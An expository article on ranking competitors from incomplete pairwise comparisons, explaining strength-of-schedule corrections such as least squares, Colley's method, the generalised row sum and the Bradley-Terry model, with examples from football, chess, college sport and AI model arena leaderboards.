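# Ranking AI models from incomplete pairwise comparisons: strength-of-schedule methods and arena leaderboards

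## Ranking from an incomplete set of matches

A ranking from pairwise comparisons orders competitors using only who beat whom and how often. Chess tournaments and sports leagues have worked this way for more than a century. Since 2023, websites called arenas have ranked language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in the same way. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into a leaderboard.

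In arenas, as in many sports seasons, some competitors never play each other. A competitor's record therefore depends on both how good it is and which opponents it faced. In sport, the difficulty of those opponents is called strength of schedule, and statisticians have several ways of correcting for it. Whether those corrections also work for arenas depends on how a schedule affects records, which is easiest to see in a tournament that needs no correction.

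### What a full season guarantees

In a round-robin tournament, every competitor plays every other the same number of times. The top football leagues of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain use a double round-robin, in which each pair of clubs meets twice, according to *Tournament design* (2024), a research review by Devriesere, Csató and Goossens.

At the end of such a season, any two clubs have faced the same opponents the same number of times, apart from their matches against each other. Adding up the points and sorting is therefore enough to rank them. The champion is the only club that never has to play the champion, but this asymmetry does no harm. Devriesere and colleagues report that two standard methods of adjusting for opponents give the same order as the scores whenever the round-robin is complete.

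### Seasons with holes in them

In spring 2020 the coronavirus pandemic stopped leagues across Europe partway through their seasons. *Coronavirus and sports leagues* (Csató, 2020) describes the ranking rules they improvised. The German men's handball clubs voted to rank themselves by points per match, which adjusts for the number of matches each club had played but not for the opponents it had faced. Füchse Berlin had one more point than Rhein-Neckar Löwen but had played one more match, so it dropped from fifth to sixth.

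German football shows why that matters. When play stopped with nine rounds to go, Borussia Dortmund had 51 points and RB Leipzig 50. Csató added up the points of the opponents each club still had to meet and got 305 for Dortmund against 273 for Leipzig, a difference of nearly 12%. Over a full season the two totals would have evened out, so Dortmund's harder remaining programme means that its programme up to then had been easier. Is a lead of one point enough, given that? The points column can't settle it. (The league did resume, so nobody had to decide.)

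Large open chess tournaments deliberately leave matches out because they have too many players for a round-robin. They use the Swiss system, which has a fixed number of rounds and pairs players whose scores so far are similar. *The Swiss Gambit* (2023) lists the other main constraints: no two players meet twice, and each player gets a balanced share of games with the white and black pieces. As *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026) also notes, the pairings in each round depend on earlier results, whereas a league sets its fixtures before anyone plays.

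Csató (2015), in *On the ranking of a Swiss system chess team tournament*, describes how two players in a Swiss-system tournament can finish level after facing opponents of different strength. If one starts well and finishes badly while the other does the reverse, the slow starter probably met weaker opponents, because the pairing rule kept matching that player with others who were also low in the table. Organisers often break such ties by the Buchholz score, the sum of the points that a player's opponents scored. At the 2011 European Team Chess Championship, an example that Devriesere and colleagues repeat, Serbia finished with 10 points and a Buchholz score of 152, while France finished with 9 points and a Buchholz score of 179. France had faced a much stronger field, but this did not affect the ranking because the two teams were not tied on points.

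US college football is the most extreme of these cases, with well over a hundred teams in the top division and about a dozen regular-season games for each. Instead of a points table, the organisers use a committee that ranks the top 25 by secret ballot. College Football Playoff's *CFP Selection Committee Protocol and Voting Process* (2016), in its version for the 2026 season, instructs members to separate comparable teams by strength of schedule, head-to-head results and results against common opponents. No single metric decides the ranking, but members do receive statistics. For the 2025 season, the College Football Playoff changed its schedule-strength metric to give more weight to games against strong opponents, and added "record strength", which measures how well a team did against the schedule it had.

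European club football has also moved to an incomplete schedule, in its case by choice. Since the 2024/25 season, UEFA, its governing body, has put 36 clubs into one table in which each plays only six or eight of the others.

### How an arena works

The best-known arena is the platform now called Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. In a 2025 introduction to the site, LMArena itself described it as "designed like a tournament".

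In each match, a user writes a prompt on any subject and in any language, and the site shows answers from two models side by side without names. The user picks the better answer, votes for a tie or "both are bad", or keeps chatting with the pair until a winner emerges. The site reveals the names only after the vote. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* says that the site then draws new models for the next response, even within the same chat. Users can also compare two models they choose by name, but those votes don't count toward the leaderboard, according to Arena's *FAQ*. A statistical formula, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the blind votes into one score per model.

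According to Arena (2026), the leaderboard for text conversations had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models on 22 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was in first place. When Arena announced its new name, it counted more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries across all its services.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in spring 2023 with nine models and 4,700 votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) turned the votes into chess-style Elo ratings, which change a little after every match. In December, a further post, *Chatbot Arena* (LMSYS, 2023), replaced these with ratings fitted to all votes at once, because the group had the complete record and most models do not change over time. The project got its own website in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The LMArena team turned it into a company in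 2025, and it took its present name, Arena, on 28 January 2026.

Arena's nine million votes are spread over 427 models, which make 90,951 possible pairings. An even spread would give each pairing about a hundred votes, but the actual spread is far from even. All nine models from the first leaderboard of 2023 are still on the list, most of them in the last dozen places. Arena retires models that the public can no longer use, and a retired model collects no more votes. Gemini 4 Carbon has almost certainly never been matched against StableLM Tuned Alpha 7B, which was last among the original nine and is last of the 427 today. The two are connected through a chain of other models, each of which was on Arena at the same time as the next.

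### A league of four

Such chains are easier to follow in a drawing called a comparison graph. Each competitor is a point, and a line joins each pair that has met, labeled with their number of meetings. The graph shows who played whom but not who won. In a full round-robin, every point has a line to every other, all with the same number. If the graph splits into pieces with no line between them, no method can compare a competitor in one piece with a competitor in another.

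Consider a small league with four competitors and no draws. A beats B 60–30. B beats C 20–10. C beats D 60–30. No other pair meets. The comparison graph is a chain, A–B–C–D, with 90 meetings on the first line, 30 on the middle one and 90 on the last. The raw win rates come out like this:

| Competitor | Wins | Matches | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 90 | 66.7% |
| C | 70 | 120 | 58.3% |
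| B | 50 | 120 | 41.7% |
| D | 30 | 90 | 33.3% |

C stands well above B, although B won their meetings two to one. It is not hard to see how that happened. C played three quarters of its matches against D, which it beats, and B played three quarters of its matches against A, which beats it. The order A, B, C, D agrees with every pairing that took place. The order by win rate contradicts one of the three. (Thirty matches is not many, and some of that 20–10 could be luck. The example takes the ratios at face value, to keep the effect of the schedule separate from the effect of chance.)

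Whoever decides how often B and C meet also decides which of them has the higher win rate, even if every pairing still splits two to one. If they meet 90 times instead of 30, and the rest of the schedule stays the same, each wins exactly 50% of its matches overall. If they meet 300 times, B wins 59% and C wins 41%.

Missing matches can also make the ranking of two competitors depend on matches between others. A and D never met and have no opponent in common, so they can be compared only through the 30 matches between B and C. If C had won 29 of those, D, which won a third of its matches against a very strong C, would have a good claim to rank above A, whose wins all came against a very weak B. Yet A's and D's own results would be unchanged. In a full round-robin, two competitors' own points settle which of them ranks higher. Csató cites a theorem that, outside the round-robin, no ranking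 method can both ignore matches between third parties and consistently give credit for equal results against stronger opponents. Csató advises letting matches between third parties affect the ranking.

This problem affects newly released models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records five additions to the text leaderboard on 25 September 2026 alone. Each can have been compared only with models that were on the site in the preceding days or weeks, and it can appear on the leaderboard after as few as 1,000 votes, the minimum given in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Its opponents are also likely to be strong, because the site has tended to show new models and top models more often than the rest. The new model is therefore in B's position, while a middling model from 2024, with most of its votes from matches against other 2024 models, is in C's. If the new model wins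 45% of its matches, it may well have performed better than the older model, even if the older model has a higher win rate.

Retired models have the same problem in reverse, and LMSYS encountered it early. In 2023 the original version of OpenAI's GPT-4 was rated about 50 points above the version that replaced it in June, even though the ratings already corrected for opponents. LMSYS thought users might really prefer the old version, but also said that a change in the site's users might explain the gap, or that the comparison "may be unfair" because the old version had never met any model added after July. To find out, LMSYS put the old version back on the site. It was still doing well after 1,000 new votes, which is evidence against the idea that easy opponents explained its high rating, though 1,000 votes were too few to rule that out.

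### What a schedule settles in advance

An arena resembles a very large incomplete tournament, but a sports league decides before the first match who will play whom, under what conditions, and who will referee.

An arena controls only one of these, the choice of opponents. Arena picks the two models for each vote and sets the probability of each pairing, so it has as much control over matchups as any league.

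Matches can also differ in their conditions of play. In football, the one large difference is whether a team plays at home or away, which balances out over a double round-robin but may not when a season stops early. When the French season stopped in 2020, third-placed Rennes had met the dominant Paris Saint-Germain only at home, while fourth-placed Lille had already lost to Paris both at home and away. The venue of a football match is at least easy to look up. In an arena, the conditions depend on the prompt, which the user supplies. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they deliberately preset no prompts because they wanted a varied sample of real use. Two models can therefore face the same opponents but answer quite different questions. The mix of prompts also changes when the site changes how it collects votes. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from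 ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into blind comparisons, and reported that these brought in longer and harder prompts and more coding.

A football league appoints its referees and gives them a rulebook, so a goal counts the same in every stadium. In an arena, users judge the matches and also choose the prompts. Chiang and colleagues considered it too difficult to hold many different users to one grading standard, so they ask only which answer is better, not for a mark out of ten. LMArena later told users, "Everyone votes differently, and that's okay!" By January 2024, some 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

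## Linear methods that correct a record for the opponents faced

Sports statisticians have worked for decades on correcting records for uneven opponents. The simplest methods use only arithmetic to estimate how good a competitor's opponents were and adjust its record accordingly. Correcting the opponents' records in the same way, and then their opponents' records, leads to a set of linear equations that rates every competitor at once.

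### Adding the opponents' records

The Buchholz score, a chess tie-break that adds up the points of a player's opponents, is the crudest of these methods. The organisers of the 2010 Chess Olympiad left each team's weakest opponent out of the sum. *Ranking matters* (Csató, Devriesere and colleagues, 2025), a study of the new Champions League format, subtracts the points that opponents won against the team itself, because a team could otherwise make its schedule look harder by losing. By this count, Real Madrid's eight opponents had 99 points in the 2024/25 season, while those of Aston Villa, who finished one point above Real Madrid, had 65.

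A tie-break cannot correct for that, because the two clubs were not tied. The Rating Percentage Index, long familiar in US college sport, includes opponents' records in the rating itself. In its standard form, a team's own win rate counts for a quarter of the rating, its opponents' average win rate for half, and the average win rate of its opponents' opponents for the last quarter.

In the league of four where A, B, C and D form a chain and each beats the next two to one, C stood above B on raw win rate. The index puts B ahead of C, with 0.537 for A, 0.527 for B, 0.473 for C and 0.464 for D. (This keeps a team's own matches in its opponents' records. The official formula removes them, but here that would leave A with no record when we average B's opponents.) The spacing is still wrong, because A is barely ahead of B and B is far ahead of C, although both pairings split two to one. Someone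 chose the weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter, and no fixed choice suits every schedule.

Under the index, a win over a very weak team can also lower the winner's rating, because the opponent's weakness reduces the schedule part of the rating by more than the win adds (Feldman, 2026, *The Science and Mythology of Sports Rankings*). A newer formula, the NCAA Power Index, has a setting that drops such wins once a team has enough other wins.

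### Opponents' opponents, and so on

There is no good reason to stop at opponents' opponents, and Csató gives a procedure that continues indefinitely. It starts with each competitor's net score, its wins minus its losses, divided by r, the largest number of matches anyone has played. It then adds the average net score of the competitor's opponents, weighted by how often it met each of them and also divided by r. It does the same for the opponents' opponents, and so on. A competitor with fewer than r matches is treated as having played itself in the missing ones.

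In the league of four, r is 120 and the net scores are +30 for A, −20 for B, +20 for C and −30 for D. The ratings develop like this:

| Ratings include | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own net score only | 0.250 | −0.167 | 0.167 | −0.250 |
| Opponents | 0.188 | 0.063 | −0.063 | −0.188 |
| Opponents' opponents | 0.344 | −0.042 | 0.042 | −0.344 |
| One step further | 0.305 | 0.102 | −0.102 | −0.305 |
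| All steps (the limit) | 0.500 | 0.167 | −0.167 | −0.500 |

B passes C at the first correction, falls behind at the second, and is ahead from the third onward. The order changes because A and C never meet, and neither do B and D, so successive corrections favor one pair and then the other. If a schedule splits the competitors into two groups whose members play only members of the other group, and everyone plays equally often, this alternation never dies out and the procedure doesn't work.

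Most real schedules need fewer corrections. In the six football leagues that Csató examined after the 2020 stoppage, a single correction almost always gave the final order. Sparser schedules need more. At the European Team Chess Championships, Csató found that the order settled only after seven corrections in 2011 and twelve in 2013.

### Solving for every rating at once

The limit has a short description: add up a competitor's rating advantage over its opponents, match by match, and the total equals its net score. A is 1/3 above B and played it 90 times, which makes 30. B is 1/3 below A over 90 matches and 1/3 above C over 30, which makes −30 + 10 = −20. Written for all competitors together, this is

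Lq = s

where q is the list of ratings, s the list of net scores and L the Laplacian of the comparison graph, the matrix with each competitor's number of matches on the diagonal and minus the number of meetings elsewhere. The row of L for B is −90, 120, −30, 0.

Statisticians derive the same equations by least squares. The method averages the results of each pairing, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It then chooses the ratings whose differences best match those averages, minimizing the sum of squared errors with each pairing weighted by its number of matches. In the league of four, the average result is 1/3 in every pairing, and the ratings 1/2, 1/6, −1/6 and −1/2 reproduce all three averages exactly. Because the fit is exact, the number of matches in each pairing doesn't affect the ratings. If B and C had met 300 times and still split two to one, the ratings would be the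 same.

Adding a constant to every rating doesn't change the differences between them, so by convention the ratings sum to zero. Under this constraint, the solution is unique exactly when the comparison graph is connected.

Kenneth Massey proposed this method for college football in 1997. According to *The Inversion Paradox and Ranking Methods in Tournaments* (Chèze and Fieux, 2025), it was part of the Bowl Championship Series, the system that then chose the two finalists for the national title, from the 1999 season. Massey's original version uses winning margins. The difference between two teams' ratings should match the difference in their scores, and s becomes points scored minus points conceded. An arena vote counts the same whether the user found an answer slightly better or far better, so with arena data Massey's method can only use wins minus losses and loses useful information about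 how strongly users preferred an answer. Feldman cites a comparison by Barrow and colleagues in which methods that used score differences were among the best at predicting results.

*Random Walker Ranking for NCAA Division I-A Football*, by Callaghan, Mucha and Porter, reaches the same equation from a quite different starting point, a model of voters who each back one team. Each voter repeatedly picks one of their current team's games at random and sides with the winner with probability p. The method ranks teams by how many voters they have in the long run. When p is just above 1/2, so that a result sways voters very little, each team's departure from an equal share of the voters solves the least squares equation, up to a constant factor.

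They also point out that this equation uses who met whom and each team's net record, but not who beat whom. Two teams with the same opponents and the same net score therefore get the same rating, even if one beat the champion and lost to the bottom club while the other did the reverse.

### The generalised row sum

Net score and least squares are the two ends of a family that Pavel Chebotarev introduced in 1989, the generalised row sum. In the form given by Csató (2017), in *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods*, the ratings x solve

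(I + εL)x = (1 + εmn)s

Here L and s are as before, I is the identity matrix, n is the number of competitors, and m is the largest number of meetings between any two of them. The positive parameter ε sets the strength of the correction.

As ε goes to 0, the terms containing it vanish and x becomes s, the net score. As ε grows, those terms dominate, leaving Lx = mns, so x approaches the least squares rating multiplied by mn. The factor (1 + εmn) scales all ratings equally, so it doesn't affect their order. It makes the ratings equal the net scores in a complete round-robin, whatever ε is. Every pair then meets m times and, because the ratings sum to zero, a competitor's differences from all the others add up to n times its own rating. The left side is therefore (1 + εmn) times the rating, and the factor cancels from both sides.

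In the league of four, C leads B when ε is below 1/45 (about 0.022). They tie at 1/45, and B leads above it.

A value of ε such as 1/45 can be read as a number of imaginary draws. Suppose every competitor had played 1/ε extra matches against an imaginary opponent of exactly average strength and drawn them all. Least squares with those matches included gives the same equations, apart from a constant factor that scales all the ratings. Many imaginary draws pull all ratings towards zero, so opponents hardly differ and there is little to correct for. With few, the real results determine how strong the opponents were. B overtakes C once there are fewer than 45 imaginary draws per competitor.

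Colley's method, which Wesley Colley published for college football in 2001, corresponds to two of them. Its matrix is L + 2I, and the right-hand side for each team is 1 plus half its net score. If y is the vector of Colley ratings with 1/2 subtracted from each, the equations become (L + 2I)y = s/2. Halving both sides gives (I + ½L)y = s/4, so Colley's ratings are the generalised row sum with ε = 1/2, up to a shift and a change of scale. The 2 in the matrix comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a win rate as (wins + 1)/(matches + 2), as though everyone had begun with one win and one loss.

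For the league of four, Colley's ratings are 0.735, 0.573, 0.427 and 0.265. Least squares would give a gap of 0.167 between each pair of neighbours on this scale. Colley's method gives gaps of 0.161 between A and B and between C and D, but only 0.146 between B and C. The imaginary matches shrink the middle gap most because it is based on only 30 real matches.

### How strong the correction should be

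The choice of ε depends on how far one trusts the results as evidence of the opponents' strength. Chebotarev proposed an upper limit of 1/[m(n − 2)]. Up to that value, every rating stays within the range of net scores possible in a complete round-robin, from −m(n − 1) to m(n − 1). For the league of four the limit is 1/180, a quarter of the value at which B catches C. The ratings there are 54 for A, 18 for C, −18 for B and −54 for D, so no ε within the limit gives the right order. But the limit is set for the worst possible case, and this league is far from it. Even least squares, the extreme case, gives A only 180, when the range allows 270.

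On an arena, the limit would make the correction almost useless. Even if the busiest pairing on Arena's text leaderboard had only 1,000 votes, the limit would require at least 425,000 imaginary draws for each of the 427 models, while the average model has about 43,000 real votes.

Very small values of ε cause another problem because a net score grows with the number of matches. An old model that has won 55% of 100,000 votes has a net score of 10,000, while a new one that has won 60% of 1,000 votes has 200. For the leagues halted in 2020, Csató avoided this by replacing s with points per match minus the league average. Eintracht Frankfurt and Hertha BSC both had 28 points, but Frankfurt had played 24 matches and Hertha 25, so they start from −0.222 and −0.269. This works well when clubs differ by a single match, but it distorts the result when the numbers of matches are very uneven. If the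 league of four used wins minus losses per match, least squares would make the gap between B and C 50% larger than the other two gaps.

Csató finds it hard to justify any particular ε and recommends least squares, partly because it has no parameter for clubs to dispute. Arenas have another reason to stay close to least squares. Imaginary draws stabilize a rating based on ten or twelve matches, but a model with tens of thousands of votes needs very little stabilizing.

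### What an unfinished season should preserve

Csató argues for this family from axioms that describe how a points table behaves when everyone has played everyone. The question is how much of that behaviour a method can keep when some pairs haven't played.

| Axiom | Requirement | Points | Generalised row sum, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant matches | Matches between other teams do not affect the order of two teams | Yes | No |
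| Self-consistency | Equal results against equal opponents earn equal ranks; better results or stronger opponents earn a higher one | No | Yes |
| Invariance to cycles | If i beat j, j beat k and k beat i, reversing all three results changes nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Home-away independence | Swapping the venue of every match changes nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency | When the season is complete, the order is the order on points | Yes | Yes |

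Independence and self-consistency cannot both hold when matches are missing, so a method can satisfy at most four of the five properties. The two columns differ only in which of these two properties is violated, and a method that violates self-consistency cannot reliably reward a harder schedule.

Some well-known alternatives do worse. Eigenvector methods weight each of a team's results by the opponent's rating, and their rankings can differ from the points table even after a complete season. The Markov method, a relative of Google's PageRank, handles cycles badly. In an example by Chèze and Fieux, the top two players swap places after the addition of cyclic results in which everyone wins and loses equally often.

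Consistency is a useful check on a method, even though an arena has no final round where it would apply directly. If a method changes the order given by the raw records when the schedule is complete and even, it must be correcting for something other than the schedule. Invariance to cycles is more debatable, and Csató concedes that most statistical methods are unlikely to have it.

### What the correction changes in real tournaments

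The less of a schedule has been played, the more the correction tends to matter. These are some of the larger changes, with least squares or a close relative in place of the official order:

| Tournament | Share played | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Six football leagues, March 2020 | 70–75% of fixtures | No club moves more than two places |
| European Team Chess Championship 2011 | 24% of pairings | Georgia, 13th to 27th |
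| Champions League 2024/25 | 23% of pairings | Aston Villa, 8th to 15th |
| Chess Olympiad 2010 | 7% of pairings | Zambia, 47th to 89th or lower |

In the halted leagues, the relegated clubs are the same for every ε that Csató tried. Borussia Dortmund, one point ahead of RB Leipzig, stays second at ε = 0.1, but in the limit of least squares Leipzig's harder schedule moves it into second. Both clubs would have entered the Champions League either way. In Spain, the correction changes which club qualifies. Getafe and Real Sociedad were level on 46 points, and the official tie-break, goals scored, put Sociedad fourth, the last place that led to the Champions League. Any amount of correction puts Getafe fourth instead. France was the hardest case, because least squares moves Lille, with 49 points, above Rennes, with 50, into third place, which also led to the Champions League.

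In its new format, the Champions League has far more missing matches than those leagues had. The top eight teams go straight to the last 16. Under least squares, Real Madrid rises from 11th to 7th and replaces Aston Villa in the top eight, while Villa drops to 15th. GNK Dinamo finished 25th and was eliminated, but Csató and colleagues place it 23rd or higher in every ranking that adjusts for its opponents.

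Colley's method ranks the same season very differently, with Villa 7th and Real Madrid 15th, mainly because of how it values draws rather than how it corrects for opponents. The generalised row sum in that study starts from football's points, three for a win and one for a draw, while Colley's method counts a draw as half a win. Real Madrid won five matches, lost three and drew none, so football's points favour it. On an arena, where users can vote for a tie or for "both are bad", the value given to a tie might likewise change a model's rank as much as the correction for its opponents does.

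The chess examples are more extreme. Georgia finished 13th in Europe in 2011 without meeting any team that finished above it. The correction moves France, which had a much harder draw, from 19th to 10th. In 2013, the correction changes the winner from Azerbaijan, which had not lost a match, to France.

At the 2010 Olympiad, 149 teams played only 810 of 11,026 possible pairings. *Ranking by pairwise comparisons for Swiss-system tournaments* (Csató, 2015) converted each match score into a ratio, so that a 4–0 win might count as 5 to 1. It then applied least squares to the logarithms of the ratios, which again leads to the Laplacian. Four ways of converting scores to ratios gave nearly the same order. The same four teams filled the top four places in every version, and the teams that moved by many places were lower in the ranking.

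Showing that the corrected order differs from the official one is easier than showing that it is better. The Olympiad offers one outside check, because the players already had chess ratings. The order of the teams by those ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the corrected ranking and 0.94 with the official one, which modestly favours the correction. For the European championships, Csató found that least squares agreed best with the matches already played, but doubted that the difference was statistically significant. No method stood out in predicting the next round, though least squares had the steadiest ranking from round to round in 2011. Devriesere and colleagues write in their review that the best trade-off between points and strength of schedule remains unknown.

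In an arena, many pairings are missing, as in the chess events, but a model may have thousands of votes, a combination that is rare in sport. More votes reduce the effect of luck on a model's record but don't even out the opponents it faced, so the schedule accounts for a larger share of the remaining error.

### When removing the last competitor reverses the rest

Chèze and Fieux prove that deleting the worst competitor from a table can reverse the order of the others, which they call the inversion paradox. In their example, there are five players, and each pair meets 11 times. P1 finishes with 24 wins, P2 with 23, P3 with 22, P4 with 21 and P5 with 20. When P5 is disqualified and all its matches are removed, P1 has 15 wins, P2 has 16, P3 has 17 and P4 has 18.

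P1's whole lead came from the deleted matches against P5, the player in last place. P5 had lost nine times to P1, seven times to P2, five times to P3 and three times to P4.

This schedule is complete and even, so the opponents need no correction, and simple win counts suffer as much as Massey's and Colley's methods do. The theorem says that the paradox is unavoidable for any method with three properties. If every stronger player beats every weaker one, the method ranks them in that order. Balanced cycles do not affect its ranking. And if one set of results repeats often enough, its order prevails over whatever else is in the record. Giving up any of these would be a high price. (Disqualifications do change old tables: in 2019 the removal of one athlete for doping altered the final ranking of the 2014/15 Biathlon World Cup.)

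This is more worrying when the results are more cyclic. In the example, P5 came last yet beat P4 in eight of their 11 matches. A full reversal cannot happen where stronger competitors reliably beat weaker ones. But the example shows that the ranking of two competitors can depend heavily on who else is in the table, which matters for a site that adds and retires models every month.

### What the ranking is for

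Feldman, who ran a lacrosse ratings site for two decades, offers a framework for choosing among methods for ranking US college teams, but doesn't test the methods against each other or name a winner. The framework separates four purposes: predicting future games, judging what teams have achieved, selecting teams for a championship and placing them in the bracket. Feldman attributes much of the disagreement over rankings to people wanting different things. Some want to identify the "best" team, meaning the one most likely to win next week, and others want the "most deserving", meaning the one that has had the best season.

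The distinction helps in choosing ε. In sport, part of the case for a weak correction is that clubs earned their points and shouldn't lose a place because of a formula. That argument doesn't apply to language models, which don't deserve their ranks in that sense. People consult an arena to learn which model they would prefer, which is much closer to prediction.

Feldman also warns against using the same formula for different sports. In men's college basketball, 365 teams play 31 or 32 games each, and by a rough estimate 35% to 55% of those are against teams outside their own conference. In men's ice hockey, about 30% are. Fewer games between conferences mean less evidence for comparing their teams, so a formula that works in one sport may do badly in another.

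No published study appears to have ranked language models from arena votes by the generalised row sum, Massey's method or Colley's. Arenas moved from Elo ratings to the Bradley-Terry model instead, which is preferable for a good technical reason. Linear methods treat a result as a difference in ratings, and these differences add up without limit. In the league of four, least squares puts A one point above D, which predicts that A would win every match between them. If a fifth competitor, E, joins and loses to D two to one, A is rated 4/3 above E, which is more than A could average by winning every match. If A and E then met and A won 94% of their matches, the result would fall short of the predicted margin and lower A's rating. The gaps are much larger on a leaderboard that includes both the newest models and those from 2023.

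## The Bradley-Terry model as a correction for opponents

The Bradley-Terry model handles large gaps in strength because it adds log-odds instead of winning margins. In the league of four, where each competitor beats the next at odds of 2 to 1, the model's odds of A beating D are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1. For A against the newcomer E, it predicts odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% chance of winning, so the result that lowered A's rating under least squares would confirm A's rating under Bradley-Terry.

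The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the method for chess in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

### Strengths and odds

Each competitor i has a positive strength πᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The odds are therefore πᵢ to πⱼ. If λ is the logarithm of π, the log-odds are the difference λᵢ − λⱼ. The Elo scale rescales these logarithms so that a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Odds of 2 to 1 then correspond to a gap of 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points, and A is about 361 points above D.

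*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty justifications for the formula. One, by Thomas Jech, explains why odds multiply along a chain and suits an incomplete season particularly well. When A and C have both played B but never each other, Jech counts A as having beaten C if A beats B and B beats C, counts C as the winner if both results go the other way, and reserves judgment otherwise. In the league of four, the first case has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and the second 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so A is favoured at 4 to 1. Jech claimed that this is the only correct way to compare records from an unfinished schedule. Hamilton and colleagues reasonably find that a little bold, since other curves are possible. The Thurstone-Mosteller model, for example, uses the normal distribution, though in practice the two models usually give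 very similar results.

The formula also assumes that 426 free numbers can reproduce the true win probability of each of the 90,951 possible pairings on Arena. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) examined real match records and found that most games depart significantly from the Bradley-Terry model and from the assumption that strengths stay constant. When no set of strengths fits every pairing, the fitted strengths depend partly on which models played each other, so the formula no longer fully corrects for the schedule.

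### Actual wins and expected wins

The standard way to estimate the strengths is to choose those that make the observed results most probable. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, the probability of the whole record is, up to a constant, the product over all pairs of

P(i beats j)^wᵢⱼ × P(j beats i)^wⱼᵢ

This product, as a function of the strengths, is called the likelihood. For A and B alone, it is p⁶⁰(1 − p)³⁰, which is largest when p is 2/3.

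For the whole league, take the logarithm, so that the product becomes a sum, and raise λᵢ slightly. Every match that i won increases the sum at a rate of 1 − p, where p was i's probability of winning it. Every match that i lost decreases the sum at a rate of p. At the maximum, the increases and decreases cancel, which leaves

wᵢ = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ P(i beats j)

where wᵢ is i's total number of wins and mᵢⱼ is the number of times i and j met. Each competitor's actual wins must equal its expected wins against the opponents it really faced. Strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 do this for the league of four. B, for example, should win a third of its 90 matches against A and two thirds of its 30 against C, which makes 30 + 20 = 50, and B did win 50.

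This condition corrects for strength of schedule. Suppose two competitors have the same record, but one faced stronger opponents. If the model gave both the same strength, it would predict fewer wins for the one with the harder schedule. Since their records are equal, the fit has to rate that competitor higher. The opponents' strengths must satisfy the same condition against their own opponents, and so on through the comparison graph.

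*KRACH Ratings for D1 College Hockey (2013-2014)* explains Ken's Rating for American College Hockey (KRACH), a Bradley-Terry rating, and rearranges the condition to show the correction for opponents. Team i's strength equals its ratio of wins to losses multiplied by its strength of schedule. Strength of schedule is a weighted average of the opponents' strengths, with opponent j's weight proportional to mᵢⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ).

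| Competitor | Wins per loss | Strength of schedule | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8 |
| B | 0.71 | 5.60 | 4 |
| C | 1.40 | 1.43 | 2 |
| D | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1 |

C has almost twice as many wins per loss as B, but B's schedule was nearly four times as strong.

The strengths appear on both sides of the equation, so a computer finds them by iteration. It starts with equal strengths, divides each competitor's wins by the sum of mᵢⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ) over its opponents, and repeats the calculation with the resulting strengths. In the league of four, the first iteration ranks the competitors by win rate, with C above B, and B passes C in the fifth iteration.

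The KRACH page gives two reasons for replacing the Rating Percentage Index with this rating. First, the index adds its parts, so a team's own results can never move its rating by more than 0.25. KRACH multiplies record by schedule, so a good enough record can outweigh any schedule. Second, the index can misjudge groups of teams that mostly play each other. When the MAAC conference was new to top-level hockey, its better teams had high win rates from beating other MAAC teams, and the index counted them as strong opponents for everyone else. In KRACH, even a few games against outsiders can set the level of the whole conference. Language models of the same generation form similar groups, since they collect many of their votes against each other.

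Another version of the correction, which Hamilton and colleagues take from Firth, adjusts the number of matches instead of the record. A match against a strong opponent counts as less than one "effective match" and a match against a weak opponent as more. B and C each played 120 matches, but B's count as 83 effective matches and C's as 175. B therefore has 50 wins from 83, or 60%, and C has 70 from 175, or 40%. These are also the win rates that the fitted strengths predict if every pair in the league met equally often. The page *2018-2019 ECAC Bradley-Terry Ratings* similarly uses a hockey conference's mid-season results to project each team's final record over the full 22-game schedule. The football leagues that stopped in 2020 could have projected their final records this way.

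The Bradley-Terry fit, like least squares, depends on each competitor's total wins and schedule, but not on which opponents it beat. The model therefore satisfies invariance to cycles, which Csató expected most statistical methods to violate. Conversely, if win totals contain all the information in the record about the competitors' strengths, the win probabilities must follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

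### A full season gives the order by wins

In a complete, even round-robin tournament, the correction should not change the ranking by wins. To prove this, suppose every pair meets m times, and let F be the curve that turns a difference in log-strength λ into a win probability. By the fitting condition, i's wins equal m times the sum of F(λᵢ − λⱼ) over all opponents j. Add m/2 to both sides, as if i had also played itself m times and won half. The sum now runs over every competitor, including i, so it is the same function of λᵢ for everyone. This function increases with λᵢ because F does. Competitors with more wins must therefore have higher strengths, and those with equal wins must have equal strengths.

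### Unbeaten competitors

If a competitor wins all its matches, its expected wins can equal its actual wins only if its strength is infinite. The same happens when a group never loses to the competitors outside it. If B had won all 30 of its matches against C, A and B would never have lost to C or D, and the gap between the two pairs would be infinite, although the gap within each pair would still be 120 points.

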